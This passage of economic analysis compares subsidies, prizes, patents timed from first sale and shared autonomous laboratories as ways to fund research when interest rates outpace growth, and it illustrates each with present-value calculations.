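Only a very large subsidy could offset a big rise in interest rates. The 49% subsidy that Akcigit and colleagues find best for basic research roughly halves a company's cost. If r − g rose from 2% to 12%, the value of a company's 20-year project would fall 14-fold, and a subsidy would have to cover 93% of the cost to make up for it. Instead of paying that much in subsidy, the government might as well give a grant and require the company to publish.

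A prize can pay researchers long before anyone uses their discovery. Suppose the discovery takes five years and practical use another 15. If the prize grows with the economy and r − g is 12%, waiting five years for it reduces its present value by 45%, compared with 91% for waiting 20 years. The government then pays 15 years before society benefits. Prizes suit mathematics because the goal is clear and a computer can check the answer. But the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes is far below the likely cost of OpenAI's search, so the company must have had other reasons to try.

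Starting a drug's patent at first sale would remove the penalty for long trials that the cancer-trial study identified. If testing takes 15 years and r − g is 2%, a 20-year patent from first sale would raise the company's captured share from 10% to 33%. If r − g is 12%, the share would rise from 45% to 91%, a proportionally smaller gain, and the company would still lose 83% of the value to the 15-year wait. The change would not help with discoveries that can't be patented.

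Shared laboratories become more useful as rates rise because they can shorten the lag. Suppose a public autonomous laboratory halves the cost of a project and cuts its lag from 20 years to 15. The project's value per dollar then rises 2.2-fold at r − g = 2%, and 3.6-fold at 12%. The autonomous laboratories that the White House wants to build could have this effect in chemistry and materials science, where robots can already do some of the experiments. Research on ageing or the climate would still need decades-long grants.
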